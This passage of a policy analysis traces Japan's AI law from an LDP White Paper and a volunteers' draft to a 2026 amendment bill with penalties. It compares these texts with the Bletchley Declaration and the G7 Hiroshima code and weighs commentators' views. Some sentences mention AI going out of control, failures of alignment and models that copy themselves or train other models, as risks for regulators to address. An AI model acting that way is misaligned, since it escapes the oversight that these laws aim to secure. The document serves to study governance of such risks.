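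In its May 2026 White Paper, the Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee nevertheless called the volunteers' draft the foundation of the Act. This is generous, because although the Act, like the draft, aims to promote AI and keep the government informed, it lacks most of what made the draft binding. Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura, who helped write the draft, were also in the subcommittee's working group and so were among those assessing its influence.

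The subcommittee's requests suggest that it did see a gap. It asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that ignore Article 16 requests in bad faith, so that Japan would not be at an information disadvantage to the United States, Europe and China in an emergency. This is nearly the same worry as in the volunteers' scenario about a Western developer. The subcommittee also asked the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements. The draft law would have applied to developers of large foundation models instead. A model can be dangerous before any hospital or power company depends on it, so the newer category could miss the pathogen case.

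### The amendment of November 2026

The government then moved faster than the subcommittee had asked, publishing a draft revision of its basic plan in June 2026, about six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* links the revision to cyberattacks and to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The draft proposed working more closely with foreign agencies and developers on misuse.

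Binding duties came up again on 11 November, when a Cabinet Office working group discussed safety duties for companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The state would receive reports, make recommendations and issue orders, and companies that disobeyed would face penalties. A week later the group presented an outline aimed at powerful AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive terrorism. 日本時事新聞 reports that the outline covers foreign companies and reserves penalties for those that defy reporting requirements or orders.

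On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the AI law, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) lists the proposed maximum penalties as a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for a business and a year in prison for an individual. The bill would also let officials inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The Chinese technology site ITHome, citing the Kyodo news agency, adds that the bill would create a duty to report serious accidents, and that AI going out of control was one of the threats behind the plan.

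Much of the government's plan resembles the volunteers' draft, including the safety duties, reports, inspections and penalties. But the plan settles several questions that the draft left open. It would select models by performance instead of scale, include foreign companies and name the weapons. Such a law would apply much more directly to the chatbot in the pathogen case, and the company would find it harder to argue that nobody had told it to test for biological danger. A fine of 100 million yen is small for a leading AI developer, though, so the law's effect would depend heavily on what the state could order. The bill's final text will determine whether an order could stop a release.

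## How the framing compares with the Bletchley Declaration, and how it was judged

Japan's government had accepted a much starker account of AI danger five months before the AI Project Team published its second White Paper. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, it agreed a statement with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. That statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), is a natural comparison for the party's texts because it shows how serious a risk Japan was already willing to acknowledge publicly.

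### What the governments agreed

The Bletchley Declaration defined "frontier" AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some narrow systems with harmful capabilities. The main dangers it identified were that people might deliberately misuse such AI, or that control might fail unintentionally because a system does not reliably pursue what people want (the alignment problem). It attributed these dangers partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

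The Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI that amplifies disinformation as its main concerns. It states that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

The Bletchley Declaration's remedies were far milder. Its signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise. They assigned developers of unusually powerful AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would deal with harmful capabilities. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances, and the Declaration did not oblige Japan to pass a law.

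On the second day, Japan also joined a smaller group that discussed testing and did not include China. In the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten AI companies that governments and developers should work together on testing.

### Point by point

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | 2024 White Paper | Draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
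| Catastrophic harm | Possible from frontier models, by intent or accident | A "destructive situation" that experts warn of | No mention |
| Control | Unintended failures, linked to alignment | Humans unable to control a future AGI | No duty to keep a model under control |
| Biotechnology | A domain of special concern | Weapons instructions as one kind of illegal output | Only in an English quotation of the US commitments |
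| Cybersecurity | A domain of special concern | Attacks among the risks already visible | Protection of unpublished model weights |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may amplify | Five recommendations | A duty to tell users when generative AI is in use |
| Developers | Strong responsibility, no legal force | A minimum of binding law | Seven binding duties |

The White Paper mentions all five dangers at least once, so it differs from the Declaration more in timing and weight than in coverage. The governments at Bletchley linked control problems to models at or just beyond the 2023 level, while the LDP team linked them to AGI, which it expected only in the future. An official working from the Declaration would therefore want to test the next major release for control problems, but one working from the White Paper could reasonably put off such tests.

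The Bletchley governments and the LDP team both admitted that they could not see far ahead. The governments concluded that this made research into the risks urgent. The LDP team wrote that nobody could predict the next year of AI, and concluded mainly that Japan should stay flexible and turn rapid change to its advantage. The team did say that basic research on making AI itself safer was important. Such research could include work on alignment, but none of the projects the team listed did.

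The team went further than the Bletchley Declaration on remedies. It asked for binding law on the riskiest models, which the Declaration did not. It also wanted to minimise risks, while the Declaration endorsed an approach that "takes into account the risks". The volunteers' draft went further still and would have made compulsory much of what the Declaration only encouraged. However, the draft had a narrower scope than the Declaration, which could also cover small specialist systems.

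### A contest for leadership

The White Paper's only sentence on the summit says that Britain hosted it, that Britain and the United States announced safety institutes to coincide with it, and that one could glimpse a struggle for leadership over AI safety. The White Paper does not name the Declaration or mention that Japan joined it.

The team was a party body, so it was free to ignore a statement by governments. Its list of hearings suggests that it was focused on other initiatives. On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended, officials briefed it on the Hiroshima AI Process and President Biden's executive order. Three of its 33 hearings have the Hiroshima AI Process in an agenda title and none has the summit, though the subject may have come up under another heading.

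The team reasonably saw rivalry in the summit, but its remark leaves open whether the governments were right about the danger, since countries can also compete for influence over a danger that is real.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The team's main reference was the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had launched as G7 chair. The team credited Japan with leading the world's rule-making and called the result the first comprehensive policy framework of its kind. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa similarly describe the framework as the first such package from the G7's leaders and a promising sign of international alignment.

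For catastrophic risk, the part that matters is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It is voluntary, like the Declaration, but more specific about what developers should look for. The G7 asks them to test their systems at several stages, especially before release, and to pay attention "as appropriate" to a list of risks. These include:

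- AI that makes it easier to develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including for people who don't work for any state
- AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems
- AI that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

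The item on self-copying comes closest to loss of control, but the G7 did not list deception or resistance to shutdown. The largest harm it described is well short of a global catastrophe, whereas the Declaration allows for a bigger disaster. The code is still more useful to testers.

The team's reliance on the Hiroshima code arguably brought these dangers into the White Paper, though the link is weak. The party had asked that Japan's voluntary guidelines for business build on the code, and the team asked the government to consider the Hiroshima discussions when deciding what a law should require. Either request could have led to Japanese rules on weapons and self-copying models, but only if the officials who wrote the rules chose to include them. The team never mentioned the list or asked for any of the tests on it.

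The draft law omitted the G7's list, even though the LDP volunteers had put the Hiroshima AI Process on an early slide. They took the law's duties from the American commitments. Copying the G7's list too would have defined "particularly high-risk areas". The draft also had no equivalent of the G7 code's general rule that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety. That rule is about as close as the G7 came to telling a company not to release a dangerous model.

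### The urgent recommendation and the AISI

The party made its most concrete response to the international debate on 14 December 2023, between the summit and the White Paper, when the LDP's digital headquarters issued a short urgent recommendation. It wrote that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making, and cited the British summit, the new British and American institutes, guidelines on secure AI development from agencies in 18 countries, and Biden's executive order. It wanted the government to quickly create an AI safety institute, with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI from across the ministries, and to connect it with the British and American ones. It also asked the government to work towards legislation requiring companies to follow the planned guidelines.

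The headquarters mentioned cybersecurity and disinformation, but not biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. It did not explain which dangers the institute was meant to address.

A week later, on 21 December, Kishida attended a 25-minute meeting of the AI Strategy Council. The council's minutes list Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo among the members present. In later slides, the Cabinet Office traces Japan's AISI to an instruction Kishida gave at this meeting, and begins its account with the British summit. The party counted the institute as the third of its kind in the world and the first in Asia.

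The party and the government had probably been preparing the same step in parallel, since a week left little time for a party paper to change the prime minister's mind. The summit, which the team mentioned in only one sentence, may well have done more for AI safety in Japan than the team's warning about AGI.

An institute can also test for dangers that its founders never listed, if it has enough staff. In December 2025 the LDP subcommittee said the AISI had 30 staff and asked for 60, with salaries above civil service levels and secondees from every ministry. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has set a target of 200, to match Britain. The party has also grown more supportive of AI summits, and in May 2026 the subcommittee asked the government to bid to host one in fiscal year 2028.

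### What the commentators judged

Some of the people best placed to judge these texts had helped write them or had advised those who did. Naoto Ikegai co-wrote the draft law and had briefed the team on European and American information law about two weeks before presenting it. Ema sat on the AI Strategy Council. In September 2023 the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, where Ema then worked, published advice on the international Hiroshima AI Process, *AIの責任ある展開に向けて*. Its researchers recommended a lasting forum for discussion and ways for different countries' AI rules to work together.

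Business groups also gave their views within the policy process. BSA, a software industry alliance, spoke to the team about regulation in May 2023. Software and deep-learning associations later had seats on the government's study group, as did an association of consumer advisers, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer and former economy ministry official who teaches at Kyoto University, also spoke to the team, together with the AI Governance Association, an industry body, five days after the volunteers presented their draft. A year later, in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Habuka described the draft law and the government study of May 2024 as strong signals that Japan was heading for new regulation of large models, but wrote that by February 2025 the country was "hitting the brakes".

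Habuka thinks the amount of regulation was reasonable. The main argument is that AI mostly amplifies existing risks and seldom creates new kinds, so a country can rely on existing laws and companies' voluntary efforts. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risk. AI makes it easier to forge a video, but forgery is an old crime and existing law usually covers the forger. The law can also punish someone who makes a biological weapon, but that does little to help after an outbreak, and the law may place no duty on the company whose chatbot helped. If people lose control of an AI system, there may be no offender to punish, and the government's own study group had found no law that applied.

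In 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee answered Habuka's position fairly directly, writing that Japan had few effective ways to deal with AI problems outside existing law.

Habuka's objection to regulating by size is stronger. The study group had rejected that approach even before DeepSeek, a small and cheap but capable Chinese model, drew wide attention in January 2025. The volunteers had partly anticipated the objection by leaving the measure of scale open. Habuka was less worried about DeepSeek's lack of built-in safeguards, noting that companies can largely make up for it with further training. But someone who wants help with a nerve agent will use the model without that training.

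Habuka also worried that companies that share information with the government might face criticism for what they disclose, while those that refuse face no scrutiny. In 2026, the subcommittee asked for penalties on companies that ignore the government in bad faith, which would address the lack of scrutiny for companies that refuse.

Habuka (2025) comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk in an appendix included in a repost titled *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*. He reports that the study group decided to leave the risks of weapons of mass destruction and large-scale disruption from interconnected AI systems to the ministries, but he does not judge whether that was enough.

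Gregory Allen, who directs CSIS's AI centre, raised catastrophic risk more openly at an event with Habuka in March 2025. In the transcript, CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), Allen recalled the 2023 letter in which company heads warned of human extinction, and the summit's focus on catastrophe. He suggested that such fears led many countries, including Japan, to consider special rules for frontier models. Habuka agreed about the timing but attributed the party's 2024 paper, which he called an exception to Japan's usual policy, to developments in the EU, the United States and other allies.

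The draft law supports Habuka's explanation better than Allen's, because the volunteers argued for it by pointing to foreign regulation, not the risk of catastrophe. Allen may still be right indirectly, if fear of catastrophe helped move the allies to regulate and Japan's drafters borrowed their rules without sharing that fear. But Allen was explaining why Japan considered regulation, not judging how well the White Paper handled the danger.

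Other commentary also focuses on how much to regulate. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions*, presents the planned law as part of a global shift towards encouraging innovation. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, also by Habuka, describes the AI Promotion Act as a law to support AI rather than restrict it. In 2024, the team had rejected the idea of choosing between support and restriction.

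### Was the modest framing a mistake?

A defender of the team could argue that its recommendations for binding law and a properly staffed safety institute matter more than a frightening description of the risks. Japan did not control the leading models, so a longer account of catastrophe would have changed little about what its ministries could do in April 2024. The ministries lacked the ability to evaluate a model, and the team tried to get it for them.

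Strong language did not lead to strong rules elsewhere either. The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

The main criticism of the team is that its weak reasons for legislating left its proposal vulnerable. Habuka attributes Japan's retreat from regulation to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the change of course abroad, and the October 2024 election, in which the LDP lost its majority. The change abroad was especially damaging because the team had argued that Japan must not be the only country without a law. The risk that a model could help someone make a pathogen had not changed, so a law based on that risk would have been easier to defend in 2025, though the loss of the majority might still have prevented it from passing.

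Advanced models are hard to assess, which makes precise rules hard to write but strengthens the case for requiring developers to test their models and report the results.

The modest tone was defensible, but the lack of any recommendation on weapons or loss of control is harder to defend. The team could have asked the AISI to start with the risks in the G7's code, which Japan had helped to write and the team was already praising. That would not have required the team to predict AGI or endorse anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.
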